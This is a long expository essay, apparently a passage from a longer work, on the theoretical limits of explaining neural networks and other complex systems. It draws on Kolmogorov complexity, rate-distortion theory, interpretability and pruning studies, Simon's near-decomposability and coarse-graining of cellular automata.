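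Unpredictable answers don't make the explanation longer. When a system predicts coin tosses, each toss adds about one bit to the complexity of the right answers and one bit to the log-loss, so the two cancel. "Heads and tails are equally likely" is a short, exact explanation of what the system predicts. Suzuki and Wang show more generally that if they replace complexity with entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability, they can't conclude anything about the length of explanations.

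The inequality is therefore strong for a system that stores many unrelated facts and weak for one whose answers follow from a few rules. A chatbot's answers depend on both facts and rules, in proportions nobody can calculate. Suzuki and Wang accept that computing the complexity of the right answers is practically impossible. They hypothesize that no short program will ever do what large language models do, since no earlier program generated text well.

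They may also overstate the importance of length. They argue that a long explanation is readable only if it is regular, and that a regular explanation can be shortened. But a telephone directory is long and irregular, and people have no trouble with it because they look up one entry at a time. The system that gives birth dates could be just as easy to understand, since it looks up the person in a table and reads off the date, and nobody has to learn the table. A neural network is harder to understand because a reader can't consult its weights one at a time in the same way.

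Another weakness is the constant among the small terms. Suzuki and Wang fix the interpreting program in advance and don't count it as part of the explanation, so whatever the reader already knows adds nothing to the explanation's length. For example, "It plays a random legal chess move" is a complete account for someone who knows the rules of chess. If the interpreting program contained the table of birth dates, a single word could be an exact explanation of the system that recites them. The inequality would still hold, because the proof subtracts three times the length of the interpreting program from the complexity of the answers.

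That deduction could be very large for a human reader. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know more than a megabyte of information about their language. If a program that read English as people do were one megabyte long, the proof would subtract 24 million bits. That is more than the complexity of the million birth dates, and over a thousand times that of a 3,000-character reply. The inequality limits explanations for people only where a system contains a great deal of information that its readers don't have.

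### From a terabyte to a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott make a less formal argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of today's most advanced models take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could compress the weights into such an explanation. If it were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler and more efficient model instead. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. They also warn that a compressed account loses rare cases, but this objection applies to approximate explanations, not exact ones.

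This argument wrongly treats the size of the file as a measure of how much there is to explain. A network that learns the board game Go by playing against itself is a counterexample. The training program has the network play millions of games and adjusts the weights as it goes, using the rules of Go but no human games. Its random choices, including the starting weights, come from a formula that generates a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting number, called a seed. Computers also round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits. If a programmer fixes the seed and the order of the arithmetic, anyone who runs the program will get exactly the same millions of weights.

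The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore no greater than the length of the training program plus a few instructions for using the result, which might come to a few pages. Rao's theorem permits an exact explanation of that length, and the training program is one. But a short, exact description is not enough for understanding. A person who reads the program won't learn why the network plays in the corner and not in the centre. To find out what the network would do, they would have to run the entire training program, and they would end up with the same millions of weights they wanted explained.

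Finzi and colleagues discuss the same puzzle for chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and stored megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the values of pieces. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, it learned almost nothing, since a small program can generate all of that information. Finzi and colleagues think this "is clearly missing the mark" because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for limits on computing power. When computing power is limited, having the AlphaZero algorithm is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips.

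The Go example also shows that a short description need not be an efficient model. The training program is tiny, but using it to choose even one move from scratch would take an enormous amount of computing. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument works better for explanations that have to be quick to use as well as short. If a person could read a paragraph and then find an excellent Go move within minutes, a computer could follow the same paragraph in a fraction of a second, and nobody would need the large network. Nobody has produced such a paragraph, which is evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

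Unlike self-play networks, language models learn from text that people wrote. A program that reproduced a language model's weights would have to contain that text or some way of regenerating it, so the model's complexity may be very large. It could still be much smaller than the file that stores the weights. Researchers can put an upper limit on the complexity by encoding the training run instead of the weights.

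The older method is prequential coding. A sender and a receiver begin with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first few training examples, and both sides train on them. Their networks then predict the next examples better, so those examples take fewer bits to send. By the end, the receiver has the trained network, although the sender never transmitted its weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that a network with eight layers could encode all the labels of one training set in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the data with the finished network, is on average at least the description length of the network's parameters, measured relative to the results the training procedure tends to produce.

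Prequential coding is inefficient for a model trained on varied text, because the code has to record every unpredictable word. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by training a "student" network on text it generates itself. At each step, the student produces a numbered series of candidate texts from a seed that the sender and receiver share. A stronger "teacher" network picks one, and the sender transmits only its number. Both sides then train their copy of the student on the chosen text. When the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's, the teacher usually picks one of the first candidates, so the number is short. The receiver ends up with an exact copy of the student, which behaves much like the teacher but isn't identical to it.

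Qiu and colleagues obtained codes of about one bit per parameter for language models whose size and amount of training data make the best use of the available computing power. Parameters normally take up 16 or 32 bits each in training, and the best methods that compress the weights directly need up to about four. Among models with the same performance, the larger ones had much shorter codes, so a model with more parameters can compute a simpler function.

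Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion about language models still looks right, although file size is a poor reason for it. A terabyte of 16-bit weights is 500 billion parameters. Compressed to one bit each, they would take up about 60 gigabytes, some 60 million times the size of a one-kilobyte paragraph. These methods only give upper limits, so a much shorter code might exist, but it would have to be millions of times shorter to fit in a paragraph.

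### Descriptions that take a long time to use

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of what Kolmogorov complexity leaves out. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he characterises organised things, such as living organisms, as those that would be implausible without a long history. An object's logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest program. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) recounts that Bennett refined this definition to allow for programs a few bits longer than the shortest. Otherwise an object could count as deep only because its shortest program happened to be slow, even if a slightly longer one would produce it at once.

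*Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) uses coin tosses, repeated 1s and the digits of π to distinguish depth from length. The table also includes the Go network.

| | Shortest description | Work needed to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A million 1s | Very short | Very little |
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | Very little, since the program only copies them |
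| The first million digits of π | Very short | A substantial calculation |
| A Go network trained by self-play | At most a few pages | An enormous training run |

The random string is hard to understand because it is long. It is also shallow, in that there is nothing more to know about a million coin tosses than the list, but nobody can remember a list of that length. The Go network is short but deep. The idea of self-play is easy to remember, but no one can work out its consequences in their head.

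An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how much the consequences of equally short rules can differ. They used rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon learned all there was to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress, because they could find no pattern in the results. With rule 54 they kept improving as training continued, and stored more and more information about the patterns. An observer with unlimited computing power would need only the eight bits in each case.

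People have limited time too, so an explanation they can use may have to be longer than the shortest exact one, because it has to include some results that a computer would otherwise spend hours deriving. Books on Go, for example, teach which shapes on the board are strong, although a reader could in principle discover this from the rules. Kolmogorov complexity sets a minimum length for exact explanations, but it ignores running time, so the shortest usable one may be far longer. Suzuki and Wang's inequality also ignores running time, which they list among its limitations.

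### Explaining how a system learned

One response to this problem is to study the training recipe, as Lillicrap and Kording prefer, because the recipe is compact even if the trained network is not. It consists of the architecture (the arrangement of neurons and connections), the learning rule that changes the weights, and the measure of error that the rule is designed to reduce.

They don't rule out a compact account of the finished network. They imagine an intermediate language in which programmers could write a good image recogniser or Go player without training it, and they would take that as a sign of real understanding. In 2019 researchers were far from having such a language. Researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not read the compressed versions.

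Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Researchers who map the brain's connections could look for wiring patterns that recur across the brain, which are probably genetic, and spend less effort on which neuron connects to which, since that is probably learned. Those who study behaviour could ask how learning changes an animal's choices.

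This approach is useful because one short account covers many systems. Someone who understands self-play can apply it to a new game or predict that a program will play badly if it trains for too short a time. But the account explains little about any one decision. "The network learned to prefer moves that tend to win" is true of every move it makes, so it can't explain why the network chose this move over the next best. With a different seed, the same training program could produce a network that chooses differently. Similarly, a description of how a medical system learned wouldn't explain to a patient why it recommended surgery, because the description would be the same if the system had recommended against surgery.

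The human genome is the closest thing the brain has to a training program. Lillicrap and Kording put its maximum information content at 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes, much of it redundant. Probably only some of its roughly 20,000 genes carry information specific to the brain. By common estimates, an adult brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal each other. Recording one bit about each synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 15,000 times the size of the genome. Recording which neurons each synapse joins would take far more.

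The genome therefore can't be a list of the brain's connections. It doesn't fully determine them either, because a brain also changes with what its owner sees, hears and does, and with accidents of growth that no gene specifies. The Go program, by contrast, generates an enormous number of exact values from a short text with no outside input. The genome also does nothing without a living cell to read it, much as Suzuki and Wang's explanations depend on an interpreting program whose length they don't count.

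A full understanding of how genes build a brain that learns might help to explain why some people develop epilepsy or why children pick up languages so easily, but it would leave out most of what is particular to one person. Identical twins begin with almost the same genome, yet if they grow up apart, one may speak only Finnish and the other only Portuguese. An exact account of either twin's brain would have to include the language that twin learned, which isn't in the genes.

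## How much accuracy a short explanation gives up

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications. How much accuracy this loses depends on how quickly the error falls as the explanation gets longer. For some systems, a few sentences are right nearly all the time, while for others, a description half as long as the full one is still often wrong.

### Answers with no pattern

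The worst case is a system whose answers follow no pattern. Suppose a system takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. The inputs can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, so a full table of answers takes that many bits. If a coin toss decided each answer, almost certainly no exact description is much shorter than the table.

An approximate description can be shorter. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the minimum length for any level of error. For a long table of coin tosses, a description that gets a fraction e of the answers wrong needs at least this many bits per answer:

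1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H is the binary entropy, which measures how unpredictable a yes-or-no event of probability e is. It is 0 when e is 0 and 1 when e is ½. Perfect accuracy therefore requires one bit per answer, and 50% accuracy requires none, because guessing achieves it. For an error rate of 25%, H is about 0.811, so the explanation needs 0.189 bits per answer, or about 198,000 bits for the whole table. About 524,000 bits, half the length of the table, are enough for 89% accuracy.

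The formula comes from counting tables. Suppose the writer and the reader share a numbered list of reference tables, and the writer sends only the number of one that matches at least 75% of the real table's answers. If a table has N answers, each reference table is that close to about 2^(0.811N) tables. There are 2^N possible tables, so the list needs at least 2^(0.189N) entries to cover them all, and sending an entry's number takes 0.189N bits. Shannon proved that descriptions of long tables can get arbitrarily close to this minimum.

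A more obvious way to save space is to store every second answer and guess the rest, which also gives 75% accuracy but takes 50% of the bits instead of 19%. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) shows that nothing beats this method for a table of only two answers. The saving comes from encoding many answers together, which makes the description much harder to use. Instead of stored answers that anyone can look up, it is a single enormous number that refers to an entry in a list too long to write out.

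Rao's theorem about random functions conflicts with Shannon's formula. According to the theorem, any explanation of such a function will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs until it is nearly as long as the full table. This can't be right, because an explanation that stores all but 1,000 of the answers is short enough for the theorem to cover, yet it is wrong on less than 0.1% of inputs.

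The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The chance that any one explanation agrees with a random table on at least three quarters of the inputs is at most about 2^(−0.18N). Rao multiplies this by the number of explanations of up to k bits, about 2^k, and concludes that the product is tiny for almost any k below N. It is tiny only when k is below about 0.18N, or 189,000 bits in this example. With that correction, the theorem nearly matches Shannon's formula, which puts the threshold at 198,000 bits.

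### A rule with exceptions

Useful systems usually have some pattern. Suppose a rule of a few hundred bits gives the right answer for 99% of about a million inputs, and the exceptions are scattered at random. Specifying all of the roughly 10,500 exceptions takes H(0.01), or 0.081 bits, per input. That comes to about 85,000 bits, hundreds of times the length of the rule.

| Accuracy | Random answers | Rule with 1% exceptions |
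|---|---|---|
| 75% | 198,000 bits | A few hundred bits |
| 89% | 524,000 bits | A few hundred bits |
| 99% | 964,000 bits | A few hundred bits |
| 99.5% | 1,001,000 bits | About 37,000 bits |
| 100% | 1,048,576 bits | About 85,000 bits |

Two systems can both lack a short exact description even though one of them has an excellent short approximation. A network's high Kolmogorov complexity is therefore not enough to determine how well a paragraph could describe it.

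Real networks also seem to contain both general rules and specific facts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate the parts of a network's weights that store memorised data from the parts that many inputs share. When they suppressed the memorising parts in language models, the models recited much less memorised text. The models also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but kept their general logical reasoning and could still find facts in a text they were given.

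Shannon's formula describes random functions on average, so it doesn't give the trade-off for one particular network. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) uses a later version of the theory that applies to individual objects. The paper looks for the simplest set of weights that keeps a network's performance on its training data within a chosen margin.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured a similar trade-off for proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks averaged 99.9% accuracy. Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The team found that the networks give more weight to larger numbers and copy the number with the most weight. Using part of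 this explanation, they proved an accuracy of about 95% in 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer. Their best proof with about 2²¹ operations used the whole explanation and guaranteed an accuracy of only 70%.

The networks were just as accurate as before, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less. Each network contained small effects that fitted no pattern the team could find. Unless a proof calculates how these effects combine, its guarantee has to cover the worst case, even if the effects mostly cancel out in practice. The problem gets worse as a network gets deeper. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how researchers could build such proofs automatically, using a tool that breaks a network's activations into features, the properties of the input that the network represents. This method gave meaningful guarantees for single layers, but the error terms were too large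 to guarantee anything about a whole model.

### Systems with many inputs

Many systems output a number, and produce similar numbers for similar inputs. For example, a program that values houses might change its estimate by at most £2,000 for each extra square metre. Rao explains such a system approximately by dividing each input's range into equal steps and recording one output for each combination of steps. With ten steps per input, one input needs 10 recorded values, three need 1,000, and 20 need 10²⁰. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of steps for every input, so with 20 inputs it multiplies the number of values by about a million.

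Rao concludes that this exponential growth is intrinsic to explaining smooth functions, but the method shows only that an explanation of this length is sufficient. For example, a program that adds up 20 numbers is smooth, and one line explains it exactly. Rao also gives a theorem about the minimum length, but that minimum grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The theorem also fails for a program that always gives the same output, which needs almost no explanation.

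Still, some smooth functions need explanations whose length grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, dividing the range of each of 20 inputs in half gives 1,048,576 combinations. A coin toss for each combination could decide whether the function's output rises slightly or dips in the middle of it. An explanation that correctly describes every rise and dip has to contain as much information as the full list of coin tosses.

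The explanation can be much shorter if only some combinations of inputs ever occur. For instance, most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and no camera is likely to produce them. Rao shows that the average error depends on how many independent ways the real data can vary. If data with 1,000 inputs can vary in only ten ways, the number of recorded values grows with the tenth power of the precision rather than the thousandth. But an explanation fitted to ordinary inputs may be badly wrong about an unusual one.

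### Explaining one decision at a time

A global explanation covers everything a system does, while a local one covers only inputs similar to a particular case. For a given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate on those inputs as the best global one, because the global explanation could also be used as the local one.

Rao goes further and argues that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. This is right for small neighbourhoods. If the house-price program values a house at £300,000 and an error of £10,000 is acceptable, "about £300,000" is accurate enough for every otherwise identical house within five square metres of its size. For a larger neighbourhood, Rao divides it into small regions and proposes a program that finds the right region and returns its value. But unless the values follow a pattern, the program must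 store them, and their number again grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

An accurate local explanation can also leave out what people most want to know. A seller who is told "about £300,000" doesn't learn whether the garden or the new roof made the difference. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study explanations that list which inputs were enough to produce a decision. Fixing the listed inputs must keep the decision the same with at least a chosen probability, and every listed input must be necessary. A local explanation of this kind may be short and still be very hard to find. Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022 that finding such a list for a single decision is NP-hard even for decision trees, so no known method is fast in every case. Bassan and colleagues prove that the equivalent list for a model's decisions in general is, surprisingly, easier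 to find. When the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, there is an efficient method even for neural networks.

### Whether regulation can demand accurate explanations

Rao argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Rao reasons that unrestricted models can be arbitrarily complex, that a readable explanation of a very complex model must be wrong somewhere, and that the error becomes serious as complexity increases.

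The last step doesn't follow, because Rao's limit applies to the worst error on any single input. For a yes-or-no system, a single wrong answer in a trillion counts as the largest possible error, however complex the system is. The average error can stay tiny as complexity grows. Suppose a system has 50 yes-or-no inputs, and a short rule fails at random on one in a million combinations of them. There are about 1.1 billion exceptions, so an exact description takes around 3 gigabytes, but the rule is right 99.9999% of the time.

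Rao also conflates capability with complexity. A table of coin tosses is very complex but useless, and a Go network trained by self-play is very capable but has a short exact description.

A weaker version of the claim is true. Regulators can't guarantee a short, accurate explanation for every conceivable system, because some systems, such as the random table, don't have one. They may still be able to get one for a particular system. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, could be contradictory for complex models because it requires them to be both explainable and accurate. However, the phrase Rao quotes from it, "sufficient transparency", doesn't require negligible error.

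Rao's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Rao recommends that regulators specify, for each purpose, which inputs an explanation must cover, how much error is acceptable and what form the explanation may take, and that they allow less error where the risks are higher.

### Rare cases

Average accuracy doesn't show where an explanation's errors are. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right. A compressed explanation loses these cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who wrote that explaining leads people to look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions.

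The strongest objection to relying on approximate explanations is that they can be wrong about the cases that matter most. Suppose that all the harm in the earlier example comes from 0.01% of the inputs, about 105 of them, and that all 105 are exceptions to the rule. The rule is still 99% accurate, but it is wrong about every dangerous case. Even an 83,000-bit description that is 99.99% accurate could be wrong about all 105.

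Accuracy on rare cases also drops when engineers shrink a network by pruning it, which means setting many of its weights to zero. A pruned network is a simpler approximation of the original rather than an explanation of it, but researchers can measure what it loses. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but 170 classes did significantly better or worse than that average change would suggest. The losses were concentrated in a small number of classes. Some of the lost accuracy may not have been worth keeping, because people judged that 20% of the images on which pruned and unpruned networks typically disagreed had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images.

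In medicine, the rare cases can be the ones that matter most. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned networks that classify chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. The X-ray collection had 44,625 training images with no disease and only 88 of its rarest condition. With all four pruning methods, performance generally fell sooner and further on rarer conditions than on common ones, a difference that was not visible in the average. Khalid and colleagues suspect that a network represents common diseases in many overlapping ways but depends on only a few connections for rare ones.

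One answer to the objection is to give some errors more weight than others. Rate-distortion theory lets its user choose the measure of error, so a mistake about a dangerous input can count a thousand times as much as any other. The best way to use extra bits in the example is then to list the dangerous inputs, which takes about 1,500 bits, compared with 85,000 for all the exceptions. The rule and the list would fit on a page and be right about every dangerous case, though still wrong about nearly 1% of the others. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) recommends much the same priority, since despite its title it defends interpretability research as a way of narrowing "the most dangerous blind spots".

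But someone has to know which inputs are dangerous before they can write the list, and testing inputs at random is a slow way to find out. A thousand tests would have only about a 10% chance of including one or more of the 105, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30,000 tests. People who want to cause harm don't choose inputs at random, so they may find the dangerous ones first. A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, and a new kind of misuse may make some inputs dangerous that nobody had worried about.

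Researchers can narrow the search by running the explanation and the system side by side and noting where they disagree. Hooker and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for pruned networks, to pick out unusual images for people to inspect. In the example, a comparison on every input would find all 10,500 or so exceptions. About one in 100 of those would be dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 of all inputs, but someone would still have to recognise the dangerous ones.

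## How complex systems can be understood through their parts and levels

People usually explain a complicated thing through its parts or without the finest details, and rarely by compressing a list of everything it does. A mechanic explains an engine part by part, and a weather forecaster describes a storm without mentioning molecules. In 1962, Simon tried to work out why so many complex systems can be explained in these ways, and what would happen with a system that couldn't be.

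### Two watchmakers

Simon tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and an unfinished assembly falls to pieces whenever its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on it when he takes a call. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. A call undoes the assembly of only a few parts, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

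Suppose there is one chance in 100 of a call while either man is adding a part. Tempus then finishes a watch in about one attempt in 23,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but nine out of ten attempts at an assembly succeed. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. His estimate is rough because it counts only five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, when most run to the full ten. An exact calculation gives about 2,000 times, because Tempus has to fit some 2.3 million parts for every finished watch and Hora about 1,170.

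Simon used the story to make a point about evolution. A complex organism can arise much faster if the simpler forms along the way are stable, so most complex things in nature should consist of parts within parts, as organs consist of tissues and tissues of cells. He didn't take the story's numbers seriously because its assumptions are unrealistic.

A problem is also easier to solve when its parts can be solved separately. A safe with ten dials and 100 settings on each has 10²⁰ combinations, and a thief would have to try half of them on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough, because the thief can check each dial without knowing anything about the other nine. Researchers studying a complex system similarly need a part whose behaviour they can test without first understanding the rest.

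### Near-decomposability

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. The table gives invented figures for two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each number shows how fast one cubicle warms, in degrees per hour, for every degree by which the other is hotter.

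| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | **1** | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | **1** | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | **1** |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **1** | – |

The large numbers form a block for each room. If the four cubicles start at different temperatures, these rates produce the following results.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 26° | 18° | 14° | 10° |
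| After 3 hours | 21.4° | 21.4° | 12.6° | 12.6° |
| After 4 days | 17.1° | 17.1° | 16.9° | 16.9° |

Over a few hours, the temperatures in each room settle almost as if the other room didn't exist. Someone who ignored room B could still forecast the temperature of A1 an hour ahead to within about 0.2 degrees. Over several days the rooms do affect each other, but by then one thermometer in each room is enough to predict all later temperatures, because the heat that reaches room B depends only on the average temperature of room A's cubicles. Simon and the economist Albert Ando showed in 1961 that nearly decomposable systems in general behave approximately this way.

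Chemists rely on the same property when they treat a molecule as a unit. Breaking a typical covalent bond inside a molecule takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for a hydrogen bond, one of the weaker ties between molecules. An economy is harder to divide this way. Most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so consumption has strong ties to almost every group of industries.

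Very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable. Simon thought such systems were common in nature, but he recognised that this impression could be misleading, because complex systems without that structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". Analysing them would take more memory or calculation than people can manage. The systems that science has explained are therefore a biased sample. Simon believed that evolution accounted for at least half of the order people see, and he left open what explained the rest.

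Herbert Simon's story about the watchmakers applies to systems that form from smaller stable parts. Training adjusts all of a neural network's weights together, so the story gives no reason to expect a trained network to have separable parts. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it does.

### Systems with no shortcut

Replacing the temperatures of two cubicles with one room temperature is coarse-graining. It works here because the room temperatures are enough to predict later room temperatures. The scientist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many natural systems cannot be simplified this way because they are computationally irreducible, which means that no method can predict their state after, say, a million steps much faster than running all million steps. He thought this explained why scientists have so much trouble with complex systems.

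His standard examples are the elementary cellular automata, the 256 rules for rows of on-off cells that Finzi and colleagues used to train language models. Some of these rules have shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell is on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on at the previous step. After 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰), a cell is on if exactly one of the two cells that many places to its left and right was on at the start, so checking two cells replaces computing more than a million steps. Rule 30, by contrast, is almost certainly irreducible according to *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023), even though one side of its pattern contains regular, nested shapes.

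In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that Wolfram's conclusion assumes someone wants to know the state of every cell. Scientists usually want to know much less. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules. They divided the row into equal blocks, replaced each block with one summary cell, and looked for a new rule that the summary cells would follow. With blocks of three cells, for example, one step of the new rule had to give exactly the same summary as three steps of the old one, whatever the starting row.

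Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in a single lane. Each "on" cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld summarise each pair of cells by the number of cars in it. The summary cells show empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and they follow their own rule. They don't show which of the two original cells a lone car is in.

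Rule 146 is a harder case, because the pattern it produces looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and made the summary cell "on" only if all three were on. The summary cells then follow rule 128, under which a solid stretch of "on" cells shrinks from both ends until it disappears. This works because three neighbouring cells can all be on only if they and the cell on each side were all on one step earlier. Altering a block that isn't solid can change the detailed pattern over an ever wider area, but it never changes the summary, which leaves those blocks out.

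Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can and was the only elementary rule they knew of that had been proved irreducible. But some of these successes are uninformative. Rule 110 never produces the sequence off-on-off-on-off, so if a summary records only whether each block contains that sequence, every entry after the first step is "no". This can be predicted perfectly, but Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that it is trivial. Their other summaries of rule 110 leave out only details that make no lasting difference, and are nearly as complicated as the original. They have to keep 63 of the 64 possible patterns distinct for blocks of six cells, and about 72% for blocks of twelve.

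Israeli and Goldenfeld had more success with another automaton, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, that can carry out any computation. Its cells have 14 possible states, and its original rule leaves some cases unspecified. When Israeli and Goldenfeld had cells keep their state in those cases, they found a four-state summary that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else.

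The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not summarize were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions of each that swap left and right, "on" and "off", or both. They suspected that they only lacked computing power, since their experiments with other automata suggested that larger blocks make success more likely. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a faster method to search all block sizes up to seven for summaries that follow another elementary rule. They found 56 summaries that the earlier search had missed, but none for the 16 rules, and they left open whether any exist.

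Irreducibility therefore rules out a shortcut to the full state of a system, but not necessarily a shortcut to a summary of it. However, the system's rule determines which summaries are predictable, and these may not include the one somebody needs. The summary of rule 184 could help a traffic planner study jams, but it wouldn't give a driver the exact position of one car.

### A microprocessor as a test of neuroscience

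Even if a system has convenient parts and levels, researchers still have to find them. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience can do this. The study applied those methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers know exactly how this processor works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether each result was correct.

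A group of enthusiasts had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. They used this wiring diagram to build an exact simulation, which produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the games as the chip's "behaviours" and transistors switching on as the equivalent of neurons firing.

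| Analysis | Result | Why it explained little |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, some with recognisable jobs | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 removals stopped every game, 1,565 had no effect, and others stopped only some games | Transistors do small steps such as adding digits, and no transistor is specific to a game |
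| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen | A few transistors had a strong relationship with brightness | The ones examined had no direct role in setting it |
| Measuring correlations between transistors | Very weak in pairs, but strong across larger groups | Brain recordings look similar, although the chip's parts interact in a very simple way |
| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
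| Testing whether activity in one region helps to predict another (Granger causality) | Some real influences, but also some mistakes | Links between regions don't show what the regions compute |
| Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals | Some signals matched the chip's clock, and one matched its switching between reading and writing memory | Knowing about these signals reveals little about how the chip processes information |

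Engineering students learn a very different account, in which the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. It keeps a few numbers in small stores called registers and sends them to an arithmetic unit to be added. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Like Hora's watch, the chip has parts within parts, a structure that none of the seven analyses uncovered. A student can follow any one level without keeping track of thousands of transistors.

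One reason is that starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. A transistor whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* may belong to a circuit that the other two games don't need, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" could be misleading. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik made fun of the same kind of experiment by imagining biologists who shoot metal particles at many identical radios and record which damage causes which fault.

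The methods also had limits. The reduction to six signals could detect only linear relationships and treated all the transistors as one level. And researchers would have trouble recognising an adder if they didn't know that computers can represent numbers as strings of 0s and 1s.

Jonas and Kording caution against applying their results directly to brains, which are noisier, do far more things at once and have neurons with many more inputs than a transistor. They also used standard methods and studied the chip only while three games were starting up, so newer methods or better tasks might reveal more. But the chip was easier to study than a brain in most respects, because it is small and predictable and the researchers could record from or remove any part of it.

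The old saying suggests that people could understand the brain if it were simple enough. The 6502 microprocessor is simple enough for students to understand, but researchers who applied these methods to a complete record of its activity did not find out how it works. Researchers also need experiments that separate its functions, and concepts that let them recognise what they have found.

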